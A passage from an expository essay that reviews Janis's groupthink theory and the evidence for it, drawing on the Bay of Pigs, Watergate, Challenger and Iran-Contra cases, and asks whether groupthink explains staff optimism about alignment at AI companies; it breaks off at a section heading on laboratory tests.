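# Groupthink theory: how well the evidence supports it, and whether it explains optimism about alignment inside AI companies

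## What Janis's theory says

Groupthink is a theory in social psychology about why close-knit groups of able people sometimes make very bad decisions. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, proposed it in 1971. He argued that members of such groups, especially under stress, come to want agreement so much that they stop weighing their options realistically. In everyday speech, people now use the word for almost any consensus they distrust.

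Critics say that groupthink has led staff at frontier AI developers to share an unwarranted optimism about alignment. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment optimism is the belief that developers will probably manage this in time for very capable systems, and someone can hold it while thinking that today's methods are poor. The critics are making a claim about what causes the optimism, which could be false even if every employee were optimistic and mistaken, so it needs to be tested against what Janis proposed.

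### The word and the cases

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in the business magazine Fortune before Janis developed his theory. In *Groupthink*, Whyte (1952) distinguished it from instinctive conformity, which he thought a perennial human failing. He was worried about "rationalized conformity", an open philosophy that holds the group's values to be right and good as well as expedient. He criticized schools, corporations and popular novels, but his essay doesn't explain how a committee goes wrong.

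Janis gave the word a narrower meaning nearly two decades later. Yale Alumni Magazine traces the idea to a Yale seminar on the psychology of small groups and to Janis's reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He had already studied cohesive groups such as air crews and infantry platoons. The *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies* recounts one odd case, in which a group of smokers who met to help one another quit began pressing members to accept that smoking was highly addictive and that quitting was very unlikely to work. Janis concluded that they had put the group's survival ahead of its purpose, since a group that succeeded would have had no reason to keep meeting. He thought he saw something similar but subtler in accounts of how President Kennedy's advisers had approved the invasion.

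Janis introduced the theory in a 1971 magazine article, *Groupthink*. He modelled the word on the invented vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984* and intended the unpleasant connotation. He published a book, *Victims of Groupthink*, in 1972 and a revised edition, titled *Groupthink*, in 1982.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, lists the failures on which Janis built his account. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel and his advisers at Pearl Harbor concentrated on training rather than defence, despite warnings of a possible Japanese attack. In 1950 President Truman and his advisers escalated the Korean War by crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea. President Kennedy's group authorised the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and President Johnson's group repeatedly decided to escalate the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. The 1982 edition of Janis's book added the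 Nixon White House's cover-up of its part in the Watergate burglary, which Janis came to consider his best example.

He contrasted these with two decisions he judged good. They were the Marshall Plan, the American programme to avert economic collapse in post-war Europe, and the response by Kennedy and his advisers to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Much of his argument rests on the missile crisis, because essentially the same people had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. In a passage from his 1982 book, quoted in Domsalla's *Groupthink Precis*, Janis reasoned that if the same committee fell into groupthink on one occasion and avoided it on another, the cause must lie in how its members deliberated and not in their fixed attributes. Later researchers have re-analysed these cases, and some disagree with his interpretation.

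### The model of 1982

The mature form of the theory is a causal chain. Certain conditions, which Janis calls antecedents, make group members seek agreement before they have examined the options. This concurrence-seeking, the central process, produces eight observable symptoms. The symptoms accompany seven defects in how the group decides, and these defects make a good outcome unlikely.

The main antecedent is cohesiveness, meaning how strongly members are attracted to the group or wish to stay in it. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review, give its exact place in the model: a moderate to high level is necessary for groupthink but does not suffice. The other antecedents determine whether a cohesive group is in danger. Four of them are faults in how the organisation has set the group up:

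- Insulation: the group has little contact with outside information and criticism.
- Promotional leadership: the leader openly favours an option before the discussion. Janis's own label is a lack of impartial leadership.
- Missing procedures: no norm obliges members to work through the options methodically.
- Homogeneity: members share a social background and an ideology.

The remaining conditions describe a stressful situation. The group may face an outside threat of loss and have little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, or its members may temporarily have low self-esteem because they have recently failed, find the task too hard, or see every available option as morally wrong.

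According to Esser, Janis's 1972 book included only four antecedents, which were cohesiveness, insulation, leadership and procedures. Janis later drew homogeneity and outside stress from the Watergate case, and added low self-esteem at the same time, although he did not find it in Watergate. The later antecedents therefore had less support in his own material than the original four.

The role of stress in groupthink comes from a theory of individual choice that Janis developed with the psychologist Leon Mann in 1977. In that theory, a vital and emotionally charged decision can push a person into "defensive avoidance," in which they search poorly, pay selective attention, forget things, and explain away warnings. Groupthink is the collective version: members who share responsibility for a frightening decision protect one another's self-esteem and calm by agreeing.

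Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, sets out the eight symptoms under the three headings that Janis used in 1982.

| Heading | Symptom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation of the group | Illusion of invulnerability | Members feel safe from obvious dangers, grow over-optimistic and take extraordinary risks |
| | Belief in the group's inherent morality | Members take the group's goodness for granted and ignore the ethical consequences of what it decides |
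| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization | Members together construct reasons to discount warnings |
| | Stereotypes of outsiders | Members see opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to be dangerous |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship | Members keep quiet about their doubts and play them down to themselves |
| | Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for consent and overestimate how far everybody agrees |
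| | Direct pressure on dissenters | Members lean on anyone who questions the group's shared beliefs |
| | Self-appointed mindguards | Some members shield the leader and their colleagues from unwelcome information |

Several of these symptoms comfort the group's members, which is why Janis expected them in groups under strain. Feeling invulnerable reduces anxiety about a risk. Believing the group is moral spares members shame or guilt, and a low opinion of the enemy lets them feel righteous about a harsh policy.

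The defects concern what the group does with its options. Janis listed six in the 1971 article and added a seventh, failing to survey objectives fully, in the 1982 edition.

- The group discusses only a few courses of action, often two, without surveying the full range.
- It does not survey its objectives or the values at stake in the choice.
- It does not re-examine the option it first preferred for risks and drawbacks that were not obvious at the start.
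- It does not return to options it rejected early, to look for gains it overlooked or ways of making them cheaper.
- It makes little or no attempt to get information from experts, even those within its own organisation.
- It takes an interest in facts and opinions that support its preference and tends to ignore the others.
- It spends little time on how bureaucratic inertia, political opponents or ordinary accidents might upset the plan, and so has nothing to fall back on.

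In the last link of the theory, Janis held only that defects in decision-making raise the chance of failure. A badly made decision can still turn out well through luck. Careful decisions also sometimes fail, so a fiasco is not by itself a sign of groupthink.

### The Bay of Pigs as Janis told it

In 1960, under President Eisenhower, the Central Intelligence Agency began to organise Cuban exiles for an invasion of Cuba. Kennedy heard of the plan in January 1961, soon after taking office, and his advisers approved it after meetings that ran into April. The force landed on April 17. The Strategy Bridge's *Bay of Pigs* puts its official strength at 1,511 men, with fifteen B-26 bombers. By April 19 the force was losing the capacity to fight.

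Janis counted six miscalculations behind the plan. The advisers assumed that the world would believe the cover story and not blame the United States, that obsolete bombers could knock out Fidel Castro's air force, and that the exiles had high morale and would need no American troops. They also assumed that Castro's army was weak, that the landing would set off uprisings, and that the brigade could escape to the mountains if the invasion failed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show how much contrary evidence was available. The press had covered the training. The CIA had lied to the exiles and put down a mutiny among them. State Department and British intelligence disagreed that Castro's army was weak, the State Department's Cuba desk could have advised on the chance of an uprising, and nobody had looked at a map of the escape route.

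The men who accepted all this included Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and Arthur Schlesinger, and Janis thought stupidity was certainly not the explanation. He treated them as a cohesive in-group. Secrecy insulated the group by excluding people with relevant knowledge. The leadership fault was less simple than the model's label suggests, because Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else. But he let the CIA's representatives dominate every meeting and immediately answer each tentative doubt. He never asked whether anyone else shared the doubt, and running the meetings this way was a failure of procedure as well as leadership.

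In Janis's account, the group then fell into concurrence-seeking and showed nearly all the symptoms of groupthink. It kept believing it could conceal American responsibility even after news of the plan had begun to leak, which Janis reads as an illusion of invulnerability. It stereotyped Castro as a leader with a weak air force and army who was not clever enough to suppress a revolt. Senator William Fulbright, invited by the President, gave a speech stating his misgivings about the morality of the operation. When he finished, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

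Janis's main evidence for the pressures toward uniformity comes from Schlesinger. He had put strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and to Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings, and later reproached himself bitterly. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose doubts he knew. Schlesinger remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". The consensus was an illusion, because Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely differing assumptions about the plan and never compared them. Robert Kennedy and Rusk also acted as mindguards. At his wife's birthday party, Robert Kennedy privately told Schlesinger that the President had made up his mind and asked him not to push further. Rusk failed to pass on the strong objections of three officials outside the group,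 including his own intelligence chief.

The 1971 article uses other cases to illustrate collective rationalization. In the autumn of 1964, for example, some of Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would lead North Vietnam to seek peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough.

The defects are easy to find in the Bay of Pigs decision. None of the advisers questioned the CIA planners about how strong they assumed Castro was, and the group did not consult available experts. It also did not consider the worldwide revulsion that would follow if the American role were exposed, and its fallback plan relied on an escape route that nobody had checked.

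Ermarth's *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, a CIA review that also covers Janis's 1972 book, lists four other explanations from participants and commentators: the administration had political reasons to act, it was new and inexperienced, secrecy excluded the experts, and doubters feared for their reputations. Janis thought all four were inadequate. The last is the awkward one for his theory, because someone who deliberately keeps quiet to protect his career does not share the group's illusion.

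### More than conformity

Psychologists knew well before 1971 that people conform to majorities. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, cites two precedents. In the early 1930s Richard Schanck described "pluralistic ignorance", in which each person who disagrees believes he is alone and so says nothing. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed experimentally that people will conform even when the group is obviously wrong. Aldag argues that Janis would have contributed nothing new if groupthink meant only too much deference to a consensus, so Janis's theory has to be judged on what it adds to this earlier work.

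The largest addition is the role of cohesiveness. Janis's "main principle" is that the more amiability and esprit de corps the members of a policy-making group enjoy, the greater the danger that groupthink will replace independent critical thought. The opposite is at least as plausible, since people who feel secure among friends might object more freely. Janis accepted studies suggesting this, but he distinguished two kinds of agreement. As a group grows closer, he expected less compliance (public agreement without private belief, usually out of fear of punishment) and more internalization (coming to believe). In his account, members of a close group absorb the norm against disunity and suppress their critical thoughts without deciding to.

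This reply preserves the main principle but makes it harder to test. Members who have internalized the group's view will sincerely say that they feel free to disagree and happen not to, but so will members whom good arguments have persuaded. Asking people whether they feel pressure therefore can't distinguish the two groups. The reply also fits poorly with the best-known witness, Schlesinger, who never came to believe in the invasion. He kept his objections but didn't voice them in the meetings, which looks much more like compliance than internalization.

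Janis also required the elements of groupthink to occur together. He granted that all in-groups may have a mild tendency toward groupthink that does no harm to their decisions. But in a 1989 passage that Aldag quotes, he insisted that an investigator has to find "practically all the symptoms", as well as the antecedents and the decision defects. Other researchers require less. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) distinguishes stricter and looser readings of the theory, under which quite different groups would count as cases.

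Janis also set limits on where the theory applies. He thought a cohesive group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any of its members alone. He had studied small groups of senior officials under intense stress, and he extended the idea to business and industry only where "small, cohesive groups make the decisions". The executives who decide whether to release an AI model might be such a group, but a workforce of thousands is too large to be one.

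### Janis's remedies

Janis drew nine recommendations largely from the practices he admired in the Marshall Plan and missile-crisis groups. Most are meant to make disagreement part of someone's job. The leader should ask every member to be a critical evaluator, and should accept criticism of his own judgment. At least one member should play devil's advocate at each meeting. Outside experts should attend in turn and challenge the core members. The core members should also discuss the matter with trusted colleagues elsewhere in the organisation and report what they hear. When a rival is involved, the group should spend a sizeable block of time on warning signals and different interpretations of the rival's intentions.

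Other measures change how the group deliberates. Several groups under different leaders work on the same question, and each sometimes splits into subgroups. Leaders keep their preferences to themselves at the start. Secretary of State George Marshall did this so well that George Kennan, who led the working group on aid to Europe, found out that Marshall had accepted his recommendations by reading a newspaper report of a speech. Finally, once members reach a preliminary consensus, they hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. Janis liked the example of Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who proposed postponing a decision because his managers all agreed on it and needed time "to develop disagreement".

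Janis acknowledged that his recommendations had drawbacks, including long debates in a crisis, hurt feelings and a greater risk of leaks. He offered them as hypotheses because he had no research showing that they work.

### Agreement, error and cause

In ordinary use, "groupthink" combines three claims: that the members of a group agree, that they are wrong, and that pressure within the group made them agree. By 1975, Webster's dictionary defined it as conformity to group values and ethics, which doesn't require the group to be wrong. Aldag describes another usage, in which groupthink is whatever a group did before a bad result. This makes every collective failure groupthink by definition, so the word can't explain why any of them happened.

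The claims need different evidence, and each can be true without the others. Agreement is harder to check than it looks because people may keep their disagreement private, as members did in the Bay of Pigs meetings. What an AI company's employees say under their own names is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than what they say anonymously.

Whether a group is wrong depends on facts about the world outside it. The invasion showed within days that the advisers' beliefs about Castro's forces were false. No comparable event has yet shown whether developers will align very capable systems in time, so a critic who calls the optimism unwarranted has to argue from the technical evidence. Even proof that the optimism was wrong would not show that groupthink caused it. People can all be wrong because they rely on the same bad information, and Janis himself put much of the blame for the low estimate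 of Castro's forces on faulty intelligence.

Janis's distinctive claim is about cause, and it is the hardest to establish. It requires that members would have judged differently without the group's influence. Showing this at an AI company would take evidence that people's doubts shrank after they joined, or that they voice doubts elsewhere but not in meetings. It would also require ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as the company mostly hiring people who were already optimists.

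## Historical cases re-examined

Janis built his theory on a handful of government decisions. Other researchers have since re-examined those decisions with more systematic methods and better archives, and have added new cases, including a jury, a board of university trustees and the launch of a space shuttle. By 1998 Esser had counted ten well-documented cases of groupthink and five careful group decisions. The count is limited evidence for the theory, because recognising groupthink in a record shows only that Janis's terms fit it. A harder test is whether the conditions he named separate bad decisions from good ones, and the main one, cohesiveness, has separated them poorly.

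### Speeches, procedures and outcomes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran an early quantitative test in 1979. He analysed what leaders said in public during three of Janis's groupthink cases (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and both of the cases Janis counted as successes (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). Tetlock expected leaders in the groupthink cases to talk about the issues more simplistically, praise their own side more and disparage their opponents more. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues report in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that these leaders simplified more and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies, but did not stereotype the enemy more than the other leaders did.

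According to Aldag and Fuller, Tetlock thought the result might be missing because public statements may not reflect real differences in how leaders judged their opponents, and he still concluded that his findings "converge impressively" with Janis's. But if public statements are a poor guide to what leaders thought of the enemy, they may also be a poor guide to their other views. A government defending a war has good reason to simplify the issues and praise its allies, however freely its members argued in private.

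Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested a later link in the theory, between a defective decision process and a bad outcome. They scored 19 international crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War for the seven decision defects. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with many defects tended to turn out worse on both measures.

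This supports a part of the model that few people would dispute. The study didn't test whether a desire for agreement caused the defects, and inexperience, haste or a stubborn president could have caused the same seven defects. A very difficult crisis might also cause both a disorderly decision process and a bad outcome.

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), Welch looked closely at the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, and argued that Herek and his two co-authors had scored it from sources that now appeared incomplete. The three returned to the case in the next article of the same journal issue, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). If new documents can cast doubt on the score for that crisis, the scores for crises with less complete records are probably no more reliable.

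In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), the political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow examined what leads to the defects. Using the same 19 crises, they identified five factors that went with faulty decision making. Two of them, the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures, are antecedents in Janis's own model. The other three, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity, are the headings under which Janis grouped his symptoms, so their association with the defects does not show what started the process. Homogeneity and a recent failure, which Janis had expected to matter, did not correlate with faulty decisions.

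In their next study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) coded a new set of 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign-policy experts to rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information both predicted how well a decision turned out. Stress and time pressure made very little difference to either the outcome or the handling of information. This fits poorly with Janis's account, in which members seek agreement partly to relieve the stress of a frightening decision.

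### Which antecedents matter

In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley examined which antecedents of groupthink had been present in each of Janis's seven cases. He divided the missile crisis into two steps. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that the United States had to make a tough military response. McCauley thought groupthink was involved in this step, which would mean it played a part in one of Janis's two successes. The group then carefully considered what form the response should take and settled on a naval blockade, the decision Janis admired.

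Esser gives McCauley's count for each decision:

| Decision | Antecedents present, out of eight | McCauley's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink, through internalization |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Groupthink, through compliance |
| Missile crisis: to respond militarily | 6 | Groupthink, through internalization |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink, through compliance |
| Korean War escalation | 5 | Groupthink, through internalization |
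| Missile crisis: to choose a blockade | 5 | No groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No groupthink |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Groupthink, through internalization |

The number of antecedents doesn't separate the good decisions from the bad. Pearl Harbor had fewer than either of the good decisions, and the Bay of Pigs had no more than the blockade. McCauley concluded that it mattered which antecedents were present. Insulation, promotional leadership and homogeneity were the best predictors of groupthink, while cohesiveness and situational pressures such as lack of time did not predict it. These results are tentative because eight decisions are too few to compare the importance of eight antecedents, and because McCauley's list of antecedents differed from Janis's.

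Janis expected members of a close group to come to believe in its decisions. McCauley found that in two of the most famous cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members had complied, agreeing in public without being persuaded. Schlesinger's silence over the Bay of Pigs invasion fits that finding.

Tetlock and four colleagues carried out the most ambitious re-analysis in 1992. They took Janis's seven cases and added three that he had named as possible examples of groupthink. One was the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939. The others were President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. To compare such different events, they used a method called a Q-sort, which works as follows:

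1. The researchers prepare a fixed set of statements about how a group might behave, for example that the leader tolerates disagreement. Peterson, Owens and Martorana (1999), in *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research*, describe an instrument with 100 of them.
2. A reader takes one author's account of one decision and sorts the statements into piles, from least to most characteristic of the group as that author portrays it. Each pile takes a set number of statements, so the reader has to rank them and cannot call everything typical.
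3. The researchers sort the same statements again to describe imaginary groups: one that shows perfect groupthink, one that is perfectly vigilant, and several that succeed or fail in other ways.
4. They correlate each real profile with each imaginary one. A correlation near 1 means that the author's portrait ranks the statements much as the theory does, and a correlation near 0 means that the two have nothing to do with each other.

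The method has an advantage over looking for symptoms one at a time, because a reader with a list of eight symptoms can usually find an example of each. In a Q-sort, groupthink has to describe the group better than other kinds of failure do.

The profiles supported all seven of Janis's original verdicts. Appeasement also looked like groupthink, but the Mayaguez and Iran rescues did not. Although both rescues ended in embarrassment, *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes Tetlock's team as finding "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink" in them. An earlier, more casual study of the Iran rescue had reported all eight symptoms of groupthink.

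The team then tested the model's chain of causes with LISREL, a statistical technique that estimates several assumed causal links at once. Esser reports that the team found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the decision defects. The links from cohesiveness and from a stressful situation to concurrence-seeking were weak, and the team suggested a simpler model that drops both.

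Janis's defenders can dispute the finding on cohesiveness because, as Rose notes, Tetlock's team defined it as having clear, shared goals, which is quite different from the amiability and esprit de corps in Janis's main principle. McCauley's separate analysis also found that cohesiveness had no predictive value, but he used largely the same seven cases, so the two results are not fully independent.

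Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead analysed the deliberations of the jury that tried the car manufacturer John DeLorean for drug trafficking in the 1980s. They found five of the antecedents of groupthink, including cohesiveness, but none of the symptoms or decision defects. The jury had no promotional leader and followed methodical procedures, which Neck and Moorhead thought was the main reason it avoided groupthink.

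The studies agree most on leadership and procedure. Groups do worse when a leader pushes an option and no procedure requires members to examine the alternatives. But most theories of decision making would predict this. The case for a distinct syndrome depends on closeness and fear driving members toward agreement, and the case studies support those parts of the model least.

### Watergate and the meaning of cohesiveness

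The psychologist Bertram Raven questioned the role of cohesiveness as early as 1974. He analysed the group around President Nixon during Watergate and charted the relations among twelve of its members. He found insulation and six of the eight symptoms of groupthink, but no esprit de corps, because many of the men disliked one another. According to Turner and colleagues, Raven traced the groupthink to the insecurity of subordinates who had never won an election and "wanted with all their hearts and souls to be in that group".

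Janis replied in 1982 that Raven had counted too many people as part of the group. In his view, five men made the crucial decisions about the cover-up: Nixon, H. R. Haldeman, John Ehrlichman, John Dean and Charles Colson. He also argued that Dean was on good terms with Haldeman and Ehrlichman when they made those decisions, whereas Raven had thought their relations poor. With the group defined this way, Janis could call it cohesive in his original sense.

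Janis could have answered more simply that cohesiveness includes a wish to stay in the group, which Raven's ambitious rivals had. But so does almost anyone who holds a coveted job near a powerful person, so cohesiveness would then do little to help us identify which groups are in danger. Janis's narrower definition keeps the idea informative, but it makes his diagnosis depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the group. The two men also disagreed about whether the Nixon circle believed in its own superior morality. Raven thought it did, but this was the one symptom Janis didn't find. Even so, Tetlock's team agreed with Janis that Watergate was the best example of groupthink.

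Raven later proposed a different mechanism in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998): a "runaway norm" in both groups, under which members tried to outdo one another in taking extreme action against an enemy. Such members compete as well as agree, so the group's position can keep moving long after everyone shares it. The article also points out that the Nixon group came close to succeeding. If it had succeeded, its decisions would not have been treated as a fiasco.

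### What the archives show about Kennedy and Johnson

Janis wrote about the Bay of Pigs about ten years after the invasion, and about Vietnam while the war was still going on, relying largely on published accounts. By 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer could draw on declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the influence of the small group and understated that of politics. Kramer thought that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and that each wanted above all to avoid a loss he considered unacceptable and to protect his reputation.

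This changes the explanation even if every fact in Janis's account is correct. If Kennedy let the invasion go ahead because cancelling it would have made him look weak on communism, he failed to test the CIA's assumptions more because he was weighing a different question than because he shared an illusion with his advisers. Both decisions could still have been bad.

Reviewers disagree about how much of the theory still holds after Kramer's work. Turner and Pratkanis present that work as a reformulation, in which the motive to keep political power may itself produce groupthink in government. Rose lists it as evidence of political considerations and "not necessarily groupthink". Rose's reading seems more accurate, because a president can calculate his political losses alone, while concurrence-seeking requires a group.

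Kramer's account is mostly about presidents, but Janis's best evidence is about advisers. A president's political motives alone don't explain why Schlesinger said so little in the meetings. McCauley's findings partly explain his silence. The decisions that Kramer attributes to presidential politics are the two in which McCauley found compliance, and advisers who can see what the president wants have an ordinary reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

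Kennedy's advisers may also have been too new to one another to be a close-knit group. He had been in office for less than three months when the exiles landed. A chapter in *Beyond Groupthink*, edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, considers whether the group suffered from "newgroup syndrome". Members of a new group have no settled ways of working and are unsure of their standing, so, according to this idea, they defer to the leader or to whoever seems to know most. This would produce much of the silence Janis described, but through a lack of the closeness he blamed for it. The editors add that many high-level groups have the opposite problem and cannot reach a consensus at all.

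### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close the gap in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged the recommendation on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, conferred and withdrew the recommendation.

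James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer made the most systematic attempt to test this decision for groupthink. In the presidential commission's report on the accident, they found 88 statements that bore on an element of Janis's model. They coded each statement as positive if it showed that the element was present and negative if it showed that it was absent. Positive statements outnumbered negative ones by two to one. The ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

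The positive statements covered only part of the model. According to Turner and colleagues, the coding gave evidence of an illusion of invulnerability, rationalization, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters and mindguards, and some evidence of high stress. It gave little evidence of cohesiveness, promotional leadership or homogeneity. The case might count as groupthink on a loose reading of the theory, but not on a strict one.

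Aldag and Fuller doubted that the ratio meant much. Esser and Lindoerfer had admitted that any theory of poor decision making might predict the defects they found, and that they had no comparison group. Aldag and Fuller added that the rising ratio before the launch might only reflect people converging on a decision. The count also relied on the commission's report, which was meant to explain an accident and so was likely to dwell on warnings that people had missed or overridden. Without a similar count for a successful launch, we can't tell whether two to one is high.

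Other researchers read the same commission report and found different elements in it. Esser summarises three of the studies, including his own:

| Study | Cohesiveness | Promotional leadership | Illusion of invulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and Lindoerfer, 1989 | Little evidence | Little evidence | Present |
| Moorhead, Ference and Neck, 1991 | Present | Present | Present |
| Esser, 1995 | Present | Present | Absent |

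All three studies diagnosed groupthink. Rose records that in 2002 another researcher, Maier, considered two of the symptoms and concluded that the case was not groupthink. If careful readers of the same document cannot agree on whether the group was cohesive or thought itself invulnerable, then applying the categories depends a good deal on the reader's judgment.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her account begins years before the conference call, in 1981, when engineers found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the engineers studied it, judged that the joint still had an adequate margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they did the same. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous judgment,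 and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

The engineers reported the damage through NASA's formal reviews and senior managers signed off on it, so nobody had to hide a doubt or break a rule. Vaughan argued that the same habits determined the outcome of the conference call. Engineers at NASA had to support their arguments with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers strongly suspected that cold weather was dangerous but had incomplete data to support this. The managers who rejected their argument were applying their usual standard.

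Vaughan's account explains several things that groupthink doesn't. Thirty-four people took part in the call from three sites, which is hard to reconcile with a small, close-knit group. The engineers stated their objection openly, at least at first. NASA had also been flying with damaged seals for years, so the errors of one evening can't fully explain the disaster. Groupthink fits the last few minutes better, when Thiokol's managers reversed their own engineers' advice under pressure from an important customer. But giving way to a customer is compliance, which doesn't require a cohesive group.

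The difference matters for judging AI developers. A company could grow used to imperfect safety results in the way Vaughan describes, accepting each one because the last had done no visible harm. Its staff would then all be sincerely confident, even though nobody had pressed them to agree. An investigator would learn more from how the company's standards had changed over several years than from the minutes of a single meeting.

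### Overoptimism without fear

In Janis's account, groupthink is a way of coping with fear. The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart thought a group could also go wrong because it was too hopeful. He distinguished collective avoidance, in which members protect one another from a frightening choice, from collective overoptimism, in which they become so confident of success that they stop looking for risks.

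't Hart's example of overoptimism was the Iran–Contra affair. In the mid-1980s, officials under President Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the proceeds to fund the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred the government from arming. As Esser recounts, 't Hart found cohesiveness, insulation, promotional leadership and all eight symptoms of groupthink. The worst defect in the officials' decision-making was that they ignored the risks of their plan.

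't Hart also dropped the requirement of esprit de corps. He thought strong ties to the leader were enough, because they led to "anticipatory compliance", in which members did what they believed Reagan wanted without being asked. This helps explain how an absent leader can still shape a discussion. But it fits less well with overoptimism, because an official who acts on the president's supposed wishes may privately think the plan will fail and still behave much like someone who believes in it.

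This version of groupthink is the closest to what critics say about AI developers, whom they accuse of overconfidence and seldom of paralysing fear. It has less evidence behind it than Janis's original, because 't Hart chose Iran–Contra partly to illustrate his revised model. The case also doesn't show whether the group made its members more optimistic or merely attracted optimists.

### What case studies cannot show

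Most researchers in this field picked their cases because something had gone wrong. Even if every fiasco they examined had a forceful leader, they couldn't judge whether forceful leaders are dangerous without knowing how many successful groups had one too. Janis understood the problem and included two successes, but two are too few to show what is normal.

Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, chose cases in a better way. They used the Q-sort to describe the top management teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each once when it was succeeding and once when it was failing. They counted a team as successful if it satisfied the groups whose support the company depended on. The failing teams resembled Janis's picture of groupthink, and the successful ones his picture of vigilance. But profiles the researchers drew from other theories separated success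 from failure better than his did.

The details fit the model even less well. The successful teams took risks, were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, all of which Janis's theory treats as warning signs. Some of the failing teams argued so much that they had split into factions. Anyone who had studied only failures might have missed that successful teams showed these warning signs too. The sample is small, and the leaders of a large company differ from a wartime cabinet, but they resemble the executives of an AI company more than Kennedy's advisers did.

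Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the process. Choi and Kim describe a general tendency to attribute failures to poor decision making and successes to good decision making. They contrast Carter's failed rescue attempt in Iran with Israel's successful 1976 raid at Entebbe, Uganda, to show that execution can determine the outcome regardless of how good the deliberations were. Coders can partly resist hindsight, as Tetlock's team did when they judged two failed rescues to have been vigilant decisions. Herek and his co-authors reduced the problem by having outside experts rate the outcomes, but those who scored the process still had to rely on histories written by people who knew how each crisis had ended.

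The theory can influence those histories and so bias the data drawn from them. A Q-sort measures a group as an author portrays it, and an author who wrote after 1972 may have read Janis and chosen anecdotes to match. Participants can do the same in their memoirs, because groupthink is a kinder explanation of a disaster than most. Schlesinger published his recollections in 1965, before Janis's theory could have influenced them, but he wrote them regretting his silence and knowing how the invasion had ended.

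Some researchers have tried to guard against finding only what they expect. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin set themselves rules when they studied the decision by Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. They required at least two examples of each element of groupthink, used no example for more than one element, and discarded evidence whose validity another source had questioned. They still found all seven antecedents, seven of the eight symptoms and four of the decision defects, which makes theirs one of the more convincing cases in the literature. Few other studies have been as strict. Of the case studies that Rose tabulates, eight looked only at symptoms, and seven of these reported finding them.

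Even with strict rules, we cannot know what the trustees would have decided if they had been less close or better led. Janis accepted this limit. Turner and colleagues point out that he valued historical material for "hypothesis construction" but thought only controlled experiments could establish which of his antecedents cause groupthink.

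## Laboratory tests of the theory

Researchers can test the theory by creating the conditions Janis blamed for groupthink in some groups and not in others, and comparing what the groups do. They have tried this since 1977, usually by giving groups of three to six students less than an hour to settle an invented problem. Esser reviewed eleven such studies in 1998, and a few more have appeared since. The studies give fairly consistent support for the role of one condition, promotional leadership, and very little for that of cohesiveness, which Janis thought the most important.

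### Flowers and the ageing teacher

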